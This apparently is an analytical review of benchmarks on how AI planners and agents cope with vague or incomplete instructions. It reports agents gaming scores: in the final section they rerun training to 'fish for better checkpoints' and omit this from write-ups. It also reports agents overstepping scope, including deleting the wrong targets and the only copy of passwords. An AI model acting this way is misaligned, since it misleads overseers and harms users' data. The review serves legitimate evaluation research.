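Removing pictures of the scene barely changed GPT-5.4's RoboBench score on explicit instructions, which went from 74.58 to 74.88, but lowered its score on implicit instructions from 50.80 to 38.54.

An instruction to pour liquid from a bottle into a cup already contains most of the plan. It names both objects and the main action, and the reference plan is for the robot to pick up the bottle, move it to the cup and pour. A model can write this out without information about where the bottle is or what else is on the table. A remark about being thirsty doesn't mention the bottle, so the model has to look for one or guess. It can still guess fairly well because cups and bottles are common in requests about thirst, which may be why it scored 38.54 rather than near zero.

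Jiang and colleagues removed the context in a similar way when they gave LLaMA3.1-8B only the final request, without the conversation. The pattern is much the same:

| Planner and wording | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, explicit (context is the picture) | 74.58 | 74.88 |
| GPT-5.4, implicit | 50.80 | 38.54 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, explicit (context is the conversation) | 46.9 | 57.7 |
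| LLaMA3.1-8B, implicit | 22.1 | 9.4 |

The picture and the conversation both helped when the wording was implicit. The picture reduced GPT-5.4's loss from 36 points to 24, and the conversation reduced LLaMA3.1-8B's from 48 to 25. When the wording was explicit, the picture made no real difference and the conversation hurt performance. The models were therefore using the context to fill in what the request left out, but they fell well short of recovering the whole loss.

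Luo and colleagues use the run without pictures to argue that language alone cannot solve RoboBench. Their results support this for questions about perception and about where to touch or move things, on which GPT-5.4 without pictures stayed close to random guessing, but not for writing long plans. In the benchmark's general planning tests, which don't reword anything, GPT-5.4 averaged 73.74 without pictures and 70.91 with them.

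The drop in scores from explicit to implicit instructions is therefore real, but it partly reflects how easy the explicit version is. A planner that scores 75 on explicit instructions can expand a sentence into steps, but it may not be able to look at a kitchen and decide what to do. The words "using the microwave" could likewise reveal part of the answer.

### What the human scores mean

Humans scored about the same on explicit instructions (59.94) as on implicit ones (61.13). This is only weak evidence that the hidden wishes are obvious to people, because the human scores may not measure understanding well. On explicit instructions, 13 of the 18 models, including all the commercial ones, scored higher than the humans, but people are probably not worse than GPT-4o at understanding "pour water into the cup".

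The scoring probably explains part of this. Half of a plan's score depends on exact matches with the reference, so someone who knows how to pour a drink could lose points for describing it in fewer or different steps. Models may be better at guessing what kind of steps the reference contains, especially since one of them drafted the references. If the scoring method lowers people's scores by about the same amount on both kinds of instruction, comparing those two scores is still fair.

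Other human scores in RoboBench support this reading. On plans for robots with two arms, humans scored 41.93, while GPT-5.4, without seeing the scene, scored 66.47. A model that can't see the table is unlikely to plan better for it than a person who can, so the score seems to measure resemblance to the reference as well as planning ability.

The human participants' task is also somewhat unclear. Luo and colleagues write that participants received the picture, the instruction and "the candidate answer or plan to be judged". For planning questions, participants judged whether the plan could run and whether it would complete the task. They seem to have been grading plans written by someone or something else. If so, 59.94 and 61.13 would be average grades, and their similarity would be little evidence about whether people can work out what an implicit instruction means. Luo and colleagues nevertheless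 call the human scores an upper bound and set them beside the models' scores, as if people had taken the same test.

A separate check of 50 implicit instructions is not much more help. Two automatic judges rated how easy it was to recover the intended goal, and their ratings averaged 4.92 and 5.00 out of 5. The judge that averaged 4.92 was not given the picture. GPT-5.4 was not given it either when it scored 38.54 on the full set of implicit instructions, so the judge may have rated the goals as easy to recover because it already had them. Asking people to write plans for both versions, without showing them the original instruction, would settle the question.

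### Tasks that one planner had already solved

To exclude tasks that planners can't do even with clear instructions, Jiang and colleagues ran LLaMA3.1-8B with SayCan on the original ALFRED instructions and kept only the tasks it completed. This planner therefore had a 100% success rate on the benchmark's tasks with the original instructions.

With the object still named and no distracting conversation, the same planner completed 57.7% of the tasks. With the standard conversation, it completed 46.9%, less than half the rate reported above, even though the request still said "potato" rather than "one".

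Some fall is to be expected when researchers select tasks this way, because a planner partly succeeds by luck. Suppose a planner has a 90% chance of completing each of 50 easy tasks and a 30% chance of completing each of 50 hard ones. On the first run it completes about 45 easy tasks and 15 hard ones, and the researchers keep those 60. If they run exactly the same test again, the planner will complete about

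`45 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.3 = 45`

of the 60, or 75%. Its success rate has fallen by 25 points although nothing about the tasks has changed. A planner that always answers the same text in the same way can show a similar effect, since any small change to the text works rather like a new attempt.

GPT-4o-mini also changed the text when it made the requests sound more natural. It expanded one request into several sentences about the meal, ending with the instruction to put a heated potato in the sink. The fall from 100% to 57.7% therefore combines the effect of chattier wording with the loss of successes that were due to luck, and separating the two would require rerunning the original instructions.

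The levels draw on the same selected tasks, so the selection does not explain the later fall from explicit to implicit naming, but it does affect how large that fall can be. The benchmark consists of fairly short tasks that a small model had completed at least once, so planners start with more successes to lose than they would on harder tasks. The selection may also inflate LLaMA3.1-8B's score relative to other models, whose lucky successes played no part in choosing the tasks. Its lead of 1.9 points over GPT-4o-mini on explicit requests could easily come from this.

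### Choosing the wrong object

Jiang and colleagues sort failures into two kinds. In an object omission, the planner doesn't identify the right object, as when it takes "the heated one" to mean a plate. In an execution error, it identifies the right object but fails to produce a complete sequence of actions. When instructions no longer named the objects, object omissions rose steeply and execution errors became less common.

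It would be wrong to conclude that the planners got better at execution. A run that goes wrong over the object never gets the chance to count as an execution error. If *o* is the share of runs with an object omission, and *e* is the share of the remaining runs that fail in execution, then

`success = (1 − o) × (1 − e)`

Recalculating the results for the standard conversation in this way gives:

| Model | *o*, explicit | *o*, implicit | *e*, explicit | *e*, implicit |
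|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 46% | 52% | 55% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 23% | 54% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 29% | 58% | 62% | 65% |

Vague wording reduced task success mostly by leading planners to the wrong object. If it had changed only *o*, the rate at which planners got the right object, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeekMath-7B would still have had about nine tenths of their observed drop in success, and LLaMA3.1-8B about three quarters. Once a planner had the right object, it was no more likely to finish the task with vague wording than with clear wording, and LLaMA3.1-8B was clearly less likely to.

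Better planning after that point would not make these runs succeed, because even a perfect plan for heating a plate would not heat the potato. They also differ in this way from the failed warm-water plans, most of which seem to have stopped at the sink, where the robot had to put down a cup that the request had named.

RoboBench does not allow a similar calculation. Luo and colleagues attribute 45% of planning failures to missing or wrong actions, 25% to poor common sense, 24% to confused objects or details, and 6% to the wrong format. They conclude that most failures don't come from misunderstanding the instruction. But these figures cover planning tasks in general, so they don't show which errors became more common when the instructions were implicit.

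### Rewordings that change the task

A matched pair is only useful if both versions ask for the same thing. Some of the printed examples do not.

RoboBench's rewriting prompt includes a task in which the robot selects a Batman toy from a shelf of superheroes. In the implicit version, the speaker likes DC characters and asks for "a suitable toy". If the shelf also holds a Superman toy, either one would be a reasonable choice. The rewording replaces a specific object with a general one, but the correct answer is still Batman, so a planner that chose Superman would lose points despite doing what the speaker asked.

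The same thing happens in REI-Bench with a request to turn on a lamp while holding a pen. The implicit version asks for "a writing instrument", and the speaker has said earlier that "anything will do for now". A pencil would satisfy this request, but if the success check still requires a pen, it will falsely reject a planner that picks up a pencil.

Another pair from REI-Bench changes what the robot should do. The clear instruction is to "examine a credit card by the light of a tall lamp", and the less clear one is to "check underneath the tall illuminated fixture for my misplaced card". A robot that looked under the lamp would follow the second instruction exactly but fail if it were tested on the first. Jiang and colleagues filtered the dataset by counting explicit and implicit expressions, which can't detect a change in meaning.

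Other reworded requests are clear to a person without the earlier conversation. In one failed case, the request to carry a purple pillow while turning on a lamp became "Could you transport the lavender cushion while illuminating the light fixture?" People are unlikely to phrase a request this way. The planner, however, has to choose actions that use the simulator's names for objects. Failing to match "cushion" to "pillow" is a weakness in a household robot, but a different one from failing to infer what "it" means.

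These are individual examples, and it isn't clear how many other pairs have similar problems. Luo and colleagues had people check RoboBench's items and correct or remove those with ambiguous language, which should have caught some of these problems. The examples are still a reason to treat the exact size of the drops with caution, because some planners may have lost points even though they understood the new request and did what it said.

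### Stating the goal without planning

Vague wording could make a planner misunderstand the goal or plan badly. Researchers can separate these two problems by having the language model state the goal formally and a conventional search program make the plan. Jiang and colleagues tested such a planner, LLM+P, and it also became less successful as the instructions used fewer names. It generally did worse than SayCan, so handing the planning to a search program did not solve the problem.

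In an earlier experiment, reported in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023) evaluated only the goals. They gave versions of GPT-3.5 a request, a PDDL description of a household and a worked example, and asked for a PDDL goal. They gave each goal a loose score, which required all the necessary conditions, and a strict score, which also required that there be no unnecessary ones.

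| Request | Loose (%) | Strict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully stated, such as "Put a sliced apple on the plate" | 100 | 100 |
| Cut some fruits and put them on the plate | 100 | 100 |
| Set the table for two persons | 100 | 100 |
| Put the ice-cream where it belongs | 80 | 75 |
| Prepare a meal | 90 | 60 |
| Clean up the kitchen | 90 | 35 |
| Move an item to the box with three books | 74 | 74 |
| Put an item on the sofa that holds a certain book, with the book inside a box | 59 | 59 |

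GPT-3.5 made no errors in 100 attempts at the fully stated goals. It also made none in 20 attempts at setting the table, although it wasn't told what belongs there. Results for the other partly stated goals were mixed. The score for cleaning the kitchen depends heavily on whether additions count as errors, because in 11 of the 20 attempts the model included everything the researchers required but also added something they considered unnecessary. Cleaning a kitchen is open-ended, so a user might have welcomed some of those additions.

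By the loose measure, the lowest scores in the table are for requests with a single correct answer. To find the only box with three books in it, the model has to count. To find the only sofa that holds the book, it has to recognize that the book is in a box on the sofa. These requests contained enough information, but the model had trouble identifying the right object, as models did in REI-Bench.

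Xie and colleagues also found that rewording a task can affect performance even when it removes no information. They described stacks of coloured blocks either one relation at a time (the green block is on the black one, and so on) or as an ordered list. By the strict measure, GPT-3.5 got 99% of the relation-by-relation descriptions right and 52% of the lists. It tended to reverse the order when the list ran from top to bottom. So when a model does worse on a request that has been reworded to leave out information, the cause may be the new wording rather than the missing information.

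GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and later models may not make these mistakes, but the experiment is still useful for its design. A model that translates "warm water in a cup" into a formal goal can leave out the appliance, and the search program will choose a method that works.

### Leaving only the method open

Some of the block tasks test free choice more directly, because they let the model decide which blocks to use or how many. By the strict measure, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 57% of attempts when it had to make a stack with a stated number of blocks, and in 87% when any prime number would do. Planning theory predicts a difference in this direction, since a more permissive goal has more correct answers.

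Xie and colleagues noticed that the model tended to copy the worked example, so it may not have used its freedom to choose the number of blocks cleverly. A copied stack can easily have a prime number of blocks, but copying would fail more often if the request called for exactly four.

Leaving the choice of block open seemed to lower performance in another block task, where several blocks had the same colour and "a red block" could mean any of them. The strict success rate was only 14.5%, but the model usually picked acceptable blocks and then put them in the wrong order. Neither comparison is a matched pair, because the tasks also differed in other ways, and together they don't show clearly whether this freedom helps or hurts.

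Another household request in the same study asked for one book to go next to a second book, which must not move. GPT-3.5 got 99% of these right. Without the condition about the second book, it chose to move both books to the same new place. This satisfies the shorter request, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, although a user might not expect it. Whether this result is worse depends on a preference the user never stated.

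Researchers can also vary the method while keeping the wording the same. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling*, studied what happens when the usual way of doing a task becomes impossible. They asked 112 people to think of obstacles to 12 dining tasks and collected 1,085 obstacles. For "Serve water", the robot might find that the cup is broken or full of cutlery.

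Ding and colleagues' system uses a language model to check whether each planned action still makes sense. If an action doesn't, and the conventional planner can't find another way, the system uses the model to find other objects that could do the job and choose the most suitable. For example, it could use a bowl instead of a cup because the request was for water and didn't require a cup. The system completed more tasks than the others the researchers compared it with.

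No version of the request named the cup, so this experiment doesn't test whether open wording lowers scores. It does suggest adding a broken microwave to the warm-water test. The request "warm water in a cup using the microwave" would then be impossible, but "warm water in a cup" could still be done on the stove, so a competent planner should do better on the general request. Testing both requests with a working microwave and a broken one would measure how much free choice hurts performance and how much it helps in the same kitchen.

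Strong evidence shows that planners do worse when they have to infer the user's wish or identify an unnamed object. It comes from 18 models in one benchmark and 12 planners in another, with different tasks, scoring and kinds of context. The selection of tasks, the generous explicit wording and the flawed pairs make the size of the effect uncertain, but they don't give a good reason to doubt that it exists, particularly as REI-Bench's planners so often chose the wrong object.

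None of these results applies directly to instructions that leave the method open. RoboBench's implicit instructions often do so, since a thirsty person may accept water from a bottle or a tap, but they also leave the goal unstated. In REI-Bench, "put a heated potato in the sink" leaves the heating method open even at the explicit level, so the change in naming can't measure the effect of leaving it open. The warm-water pair is the only comparison here that removes the method and nothing else, and it covers one task and two old models, probably with one plan per score.

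An experiment could give a planner three versions of the same request: "heat the potato in the microwave", "heat the potato" and, after a conversation about the potato, "heat it". The difference between the first and second scores would show the effect of leaving out the method. The difference between the second and third would show the effect of replacing the object's name with a pronoun.

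## Experiments that remove information from office and software tasks

Nobody seems to have run that three-way test in a kitchen, but researchers have done similar experiments with agents that handle office work and manage software. They start with a complete request, remove something the agent needs, and see what changes.

When information is missing, an agent can fail to do what the user wanted, guess the missing detail without asking, or overstep by acting on the wrong thing or doing more than the user asked. If the request is "Bring me my cup" and there are three cups, a robot that brings nothing has failed. One that picks a cup without asking has guessed, and may be right. One that brings all three has overstepped, although the right cup is among them. An agent can do all three at once, for example by deleting the wrong file on a guess.

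### Choosing what to remove

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete requests from three sets of tasks. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, SWE-Bench Pro involves fixing bugs, and MCP-Atlas has tasks that need several software tools.

A language model first divides each request into small pieces of information about the goal, the inputs, the rules to follow or the background. It gives each piece two ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and guessability is how easily the agent could work out the right value. The pieces most worth removing have the highest priority:

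`priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)`

The name of a required output file gets the top score of 1, because a wrong name fails the task and the agent has no way to discover the right one. The name of an equally critical input file gets 0.5, since the agent might find it by listing the folder. The language model then rewrites the request without one or two of these pieces of information. In a payroll task, it removed the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings but left the names of the data files and a column heading, "Total Earnings", so most people could probably still work out what to do.

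Since the ratings may be wrong, Pu and colleagues also ran agents on each incomplete request several times and sorted the requests by what happened:

- Outcome-critical: no attempt succeeded.
- Divergent: some attempts succeeded and others ended differently.
- Benign: every attempt succeeded, so the agents evidently filled the gap correctly.
- New task: every attempt reached the same result, which failed the original test but did what the shortened request said.

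Removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 creates a new task with no missing information. Pu and colleagues discarded such cases. Of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks.

Some of those 146 may have failed for other reasons. The candidates came from 13 original tasks, and no reference model fully succeeded on four of them, even with the complete request. An incomplete version of such a task would probably look outcome-critical whatever the researchers removed. They were stricter with the other two sets, keeping only tasks that every reference model had solved at least once.

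### What agents lost and what they recovered by asking

The next table gives the average success rate of the models tested on each set. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Complete request | Information removed | Removed, but the agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

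The size of these drops depends on the mixture of requests, which Pu and colleagues chose. On MCP-Atlas, half the requests were outcome-critical, and average success on those fell from 95% to 10%. It fell from 97% to 65% on the divergent requests and from 97% to 94% on the benign ones. These results are partly circular, because the researchers had sorted the requests by whether agents failed at them.

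Selecting tasks that models had already solved also inflates the starting scores, as it did in REI-Bench. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all start at 100% on MCP-Atlas because the researchers used them to choose the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were not used to choose the tasks, and their scores still fell from 87% to 39% and from 93% to 44% respectively, so lucky successes in the selection runs explain little of the drop.

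Letting agents ask questions gives better evidence that they failed because information was missing. Agents received the same incomplete requests but could consult a simulated user, a language model that knew what the researchers had removed and answered only questions about it. Success on the outcome-critical MCP-Atlas requests rose from 10% to 63%.

Agents often didn't ask questions when they could. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score with complete requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, yet its score for partial progress was seven points higher when asking was possible. Since it received no extra information, that rise must be due to chance or some side effect of offering the option. The gains of four to seven points in full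 success on TheAgentCompany could also be partly due to chance.

Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was changed how many questions it asked. Over 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, it asked 266 questions when told that the user was sitting with it and that it should not guess, and its partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When told to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. With no such note, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points, so the 80 extra questions asked under the first instruction added only 2.3 points.

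Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made asking harder by hiding three to five gaps in each task, many of which become apparent only once the agent starts work. Four models from early 2026 succeeded on 86–91% of database questions with full information, but on only 5–39% when they had to find the gaps and ask. On software tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

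These drops make the agents' questioning look worse than it was, because an agent that misses one gap fails the whole task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database questions. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts (0.61⁴), and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. Its actual success rate over three attempts was 39%.

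### Wrong targets and excessive actions

An agent that manages live computer systems can delete something important, whereas a bug fix that fails its tests does little harm. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, which has 69 families of system-administration tasks, including deleting old branches of code, restarting a service and silencing an alert.

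Each family has 32 versions of the request, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the target, and two levels of possible damage. The simulated system and the correct safe action are the same in all of them. The request identifies exactly one object at the clearest target level, but at less clear levels it may use a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.

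After each run, software compares the system with its state before the run. A run is a safe success if the agent performed the intended action on the right target and did nothing else. Ji and colleagues tested three language models inside three agent programs, which give a model information and carry out its actions. They switched off the usual requests for confirmation.

| Agent program and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive action | Either overstep | Asked |
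|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

A run can involve both a wrong target and an excessive action. The remaining runs mostly ended with a refusal, a plan or no useful message. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 55.8% to 67.8% crossed a boundary, which is the range given in the abstract. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

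DeepSeek-V4 had the most safe successes and also overstepped the most, because it acted in 83% of runs. Per hundred runs, it had 17 more safe successes and 18 more oversteps than Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same program. The two models were almost equally safe when they acted (44% for DeepSeek-V4 and 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5). A test that counted only completed tasks would make DeepSeek-V4 look clearly better.

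Clarity about the target mattered most. Among runs in which an agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% with the clearest targets to 8.6% with the least clear, while the rate of acting on the wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Making the intended action less clear had a smaller effect, lowering safe success from 50.9% to 29.4%. Raising the possible damage barely affected how often agents acted (65.5% of runs against 64.0%).

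When several objects fit "the old one" equally well, an agent that acts can succeed only by luck, and a run that ends with a sensible question doesn't count as a safe success. The low success rate is therefore partly a result of the test's design. The oversteps are more informative, because the agent could avoid them by asking. But unclear requests do not explain all of them. Even with the clearest targets, agents went further than necessary in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, although some of those requests were unclear about the action.

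In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used matched pairs of requests similar in form to the warm-water pair. One version of each request states what the agent may touch, and the other omits that statement. Across 76 pairs, omitting it raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one example, Qu and colleagues asked four agent programs to tidy a folder, and three deleted the only copy of some important passwords.

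The effect was much smaller when Qu and colleagues used a broader set of tasks that also varied the files, the wording and other features. GLM-4.6's gap shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Results also varied between repetitions. Another model, MiniMax-M2.7, overstepped on 21.1% of the shorter requests in one set of runs and 6.6% in another.

### Unclear goals, context and rules

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how different information gaps affect performance on the same tasks. It adapts 48 tasks, such as preparing a sales report or setting permissions on a folder, and uses seven versions of each, one complete and six in which the goal, the context or the rules are either ambiguous or missing. Each of five models ran every version three times in each of four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs.

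| Version | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Both | Asked | Estimated result if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | | |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
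| Ambiguous rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Agents mostly left the task unfinished when the request lacked a clear goal. When it lacked clear context, such as which data to use, they finished a little more often but processed 62% more text than with a complete request, perhaps because they searched through the possible sources. When it lacked clear rules, they finished about as often as with a complete request but broke the rules.

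These experiments give different impressions of agents partly because they left different things unspecified. Pu and colleagues mostly removed details that determine the result, so they saw agents fail. Ji and colleagues obscured the target of an easy action, so they saw agents perform it on the wrong thing. The agents may have guessed in both cases, but researchers can see what a guess did only if the test records side effects.

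Some AM-Bench scores come from situations where the agent had no good way to succeed. In one task, the complete request asks the agent to count the lines in a file. The missing-goal version gives the file's location and some restrictions but no task. A sensible agent would ask what to do, but Huang and colleagues provided no replies. To estimate the effect of replies, they took each run in which the agent asked a question and assigned it the average score of the same model and program on the complete version. This assumes that the reply supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start.

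The 0.0% for missing rules calls for even more caution. Huang and colleagues scored agents against rules the agents had not seen. In a printed example about scheduling a meeting, the complete request prohibits opening protected profiles and validation packets. The missing-rules version omits this prohibition and includes an instruction to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". It also removes the warnings from the descriptions of the protected tools. An agent that opens those files breaks the hidden rule while appearing to follow the request, so the result is poor evidence that agents disregard limits.

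Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information for goals, context and rules. Pu and colleagues found the opposite in a smaller comparison on TheAgentCompany. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of requests when they deleted a detail and 19.2% when they replaced it with something vague, such as "a specific shade of blue" for an exact colour code. Agents in AM-Bench asked more than twice as often about missing goals as about ambiguous ones, which may be because a missing goal is obvious but a vague phrase can make a request look complete.

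Missing rules are harder to notice than ambiguous wording. According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), the wording of an ambiguous request shows its competing meanings, but when a fact is missing, nothing in the request indicates it, and a model can silently assume a value. This is consistent with the AM-Bench results, where agents rarely asked about missing rules because the request gave them no reason to suspect that a rule existed.

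### How much depends on the model

In AM-Bench, performance on complete requests did not reliably predict performance on incomplete ones. This table averages each model's results over the four agent programs.

| Model | Success, complete | Success, six incomplete versions | Asked, incomplete versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.8% | 17.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 6.8% |
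| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.0% | 24.8% | 15.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 18.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores are low partly because it often ran out of time. Huang and colleagues stopped every run after five minutes.

The agent programs differed less on average, with success rates between 16.2% and 22.2% on the incomplete versions, but results depended heavily on the pairing of program and model. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four programs, yet with GLM-5.3 it had the best result of all 20 combinations, 30.6%. With GPT-5.6 Luna it succeeded in 4.9% of runs. NullClaw's agents asked most often, in 26.6% of runs, compared with averages between 8.5% and 10.7% for the other three programs.

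How often a model oversteps can depend more on the program that runs it than on the model itself. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which checks with the user before continuing. But a program that makes the model ask more questions does not always prevent harm. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, but it overstepped equally often in both and had fewer safe successes in Codex.

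Some newer models hold back more when instructions are vague. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models placed puzzle pieces according to instructions of varying clarity. Not placing a piece avoided a wrong move but didn't help finish the puzzle. With each step towards vaguer wording, the share of turns in which a model placed a piece fell by 9 points for GPT-4.1 and by about 24 points for newer models.

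Other results show the opposite, or large differences between models of similar age. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna was among the best models when requests were complete but asked the least when they were incomplete. On the database questions that Trinh and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 resolved 23% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61%, although their scores with full information were close. Models that are better at a task are therefore not reliably better at judging when to ask.

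*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports that research agents that noticed a query was incomplete usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. In three of four conditions, those runs lost more quality than runs where the agent showed no sign of noticing. The queries with noticeable gaps may have been harder, but stating an assumption was evidently not enough to prevent the loss.

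### From hidden answers to a free choice of appliance

Most of these experiments remove information that the agent needs to reach one intended result. The household request "Bring me my cup" similarly leaves out which cup is the user's. If household planners resemble the agents in UnderSpecBench, they will often pick up a cup without asking, and often the wrong one if nothing indicates which cup is meant. "Warm water in a cup" is different because either the stove or the microwave would be a correct choice.

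LHAW's sorting method can easily confuse the two situations. Suppose the original request is "Warm water in a cup using the microwave", the test requires the microwave, and a researcher deletes the last three words. If every attempt then uses the stove, LHAW would correctly classify the shortened request as a new task and discard it. If some attempts use the stove and others the microwave, LHAW would classify the request as divergent and keep it, and the test would count each good stove plan as a failure.

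Some of the losses measured on the office tasks could also be false rejections. In one of Pu and colleagues' printed examples, the original request was for sky-blue header cells in a spreadsheet, and the shortened one was only for a change of background colour. Green cells would satisfy the shortened request but presumably fail the original test. Still, the large gains from asking show that many agents lacked information they needed.

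*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a household benchmark, comes closer to the case where the planner is free to choose the appliance. It takes 307 household problems, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit, and removes any mention of which tools to use. Any workable plan can pass, but each problem has hidden limits, such as a house with no iron or a user who worries about very hot tools. The planner is told about a limit only when it proposes a plan that breaks it, and then it can try again.

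On problems with about 40 hidden limits each, GPT-5 found a plan that respected all of them 90% of the time. Only 68% of its final plans also passed checks for safety, physical plausibility and likely success. This was the best result of the ten models. Because no version specified a method, the benchmark can't show whether naming one would have helped. The difficulty also comes largely from the hidden limits.

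The findings on overstepping may matter even when the planner is free to choose. Agents in UnderSpecBench took little account of how much damage an action could do, and a household planner with the same weakness might leave a burner on. Those agents worked on computer systems, though, so household planners may behave differently.

Asking for clarification is more useful to an agent that doesn't know which file to use than to a robot that doesn't know which appliance to use for the warm water. The agent needs the answer, but the robot will be told that either appliance is fine and will still have to choose one and make a plan that works.

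## Observation of open-ended work

Most paid work starts from a loose brief, so there is no complete version from which researchers could delete a phrase. Instead, they give agents whole projects, have people judge the results, and compare the agents' performance with that of similar agents on tasks that software can check. This is weaker evidence than a matched pair of complete and incomplete instructions, but it covers requests like "Make the kitchen nice", which leave even the desired result open.

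### Research questions without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper graded the agent's work. One question was whether changes to a language model's internal weights can measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that predicts from tables of data becomes less accurate in use.

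The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The only engineering help they received was a fix for a bug in the agent program. Most of the people the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

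The agents seem to have understood the questions. The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to the ones the graders had started with. The problems began after the agents had run a few small tests of those ideas. On the personality question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. On the detector question, it rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind would work. A comparable failure in a household task would be to try each appliance briefly and report that the water couldn't be warmed. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

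They also had plenty of warning. An AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again. (Since the reviewer never saw a good paper, it's unclear whether it could have recognised one.)

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. In a repeat of the detector question, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent program, had mostly the same faults, except that it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

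A bigger gap is that no person attempted the questions under the same conditions. The original research took months, and a good researcher given six days might also have failed. The study therefore can't show that open questions are harder for agents than for people.

### A free method and a score to beat

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test that left the method open but had a measurable result. Agents had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. The researchers compared the improvement with that from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test had not been exposed to the paper on that method.

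This is a general goal, like warm water in a cup. Everyone knows several ways to warm water, but these agents had to come up with a method that was new to them.

Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for slower training and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

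Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the write-ups barely mentioned the practice or left it out. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which had no such score to inflate, GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result. These are only a few runs with different instructions, but they are a reason not to assume that agents behave better whenever success is easy to measure.

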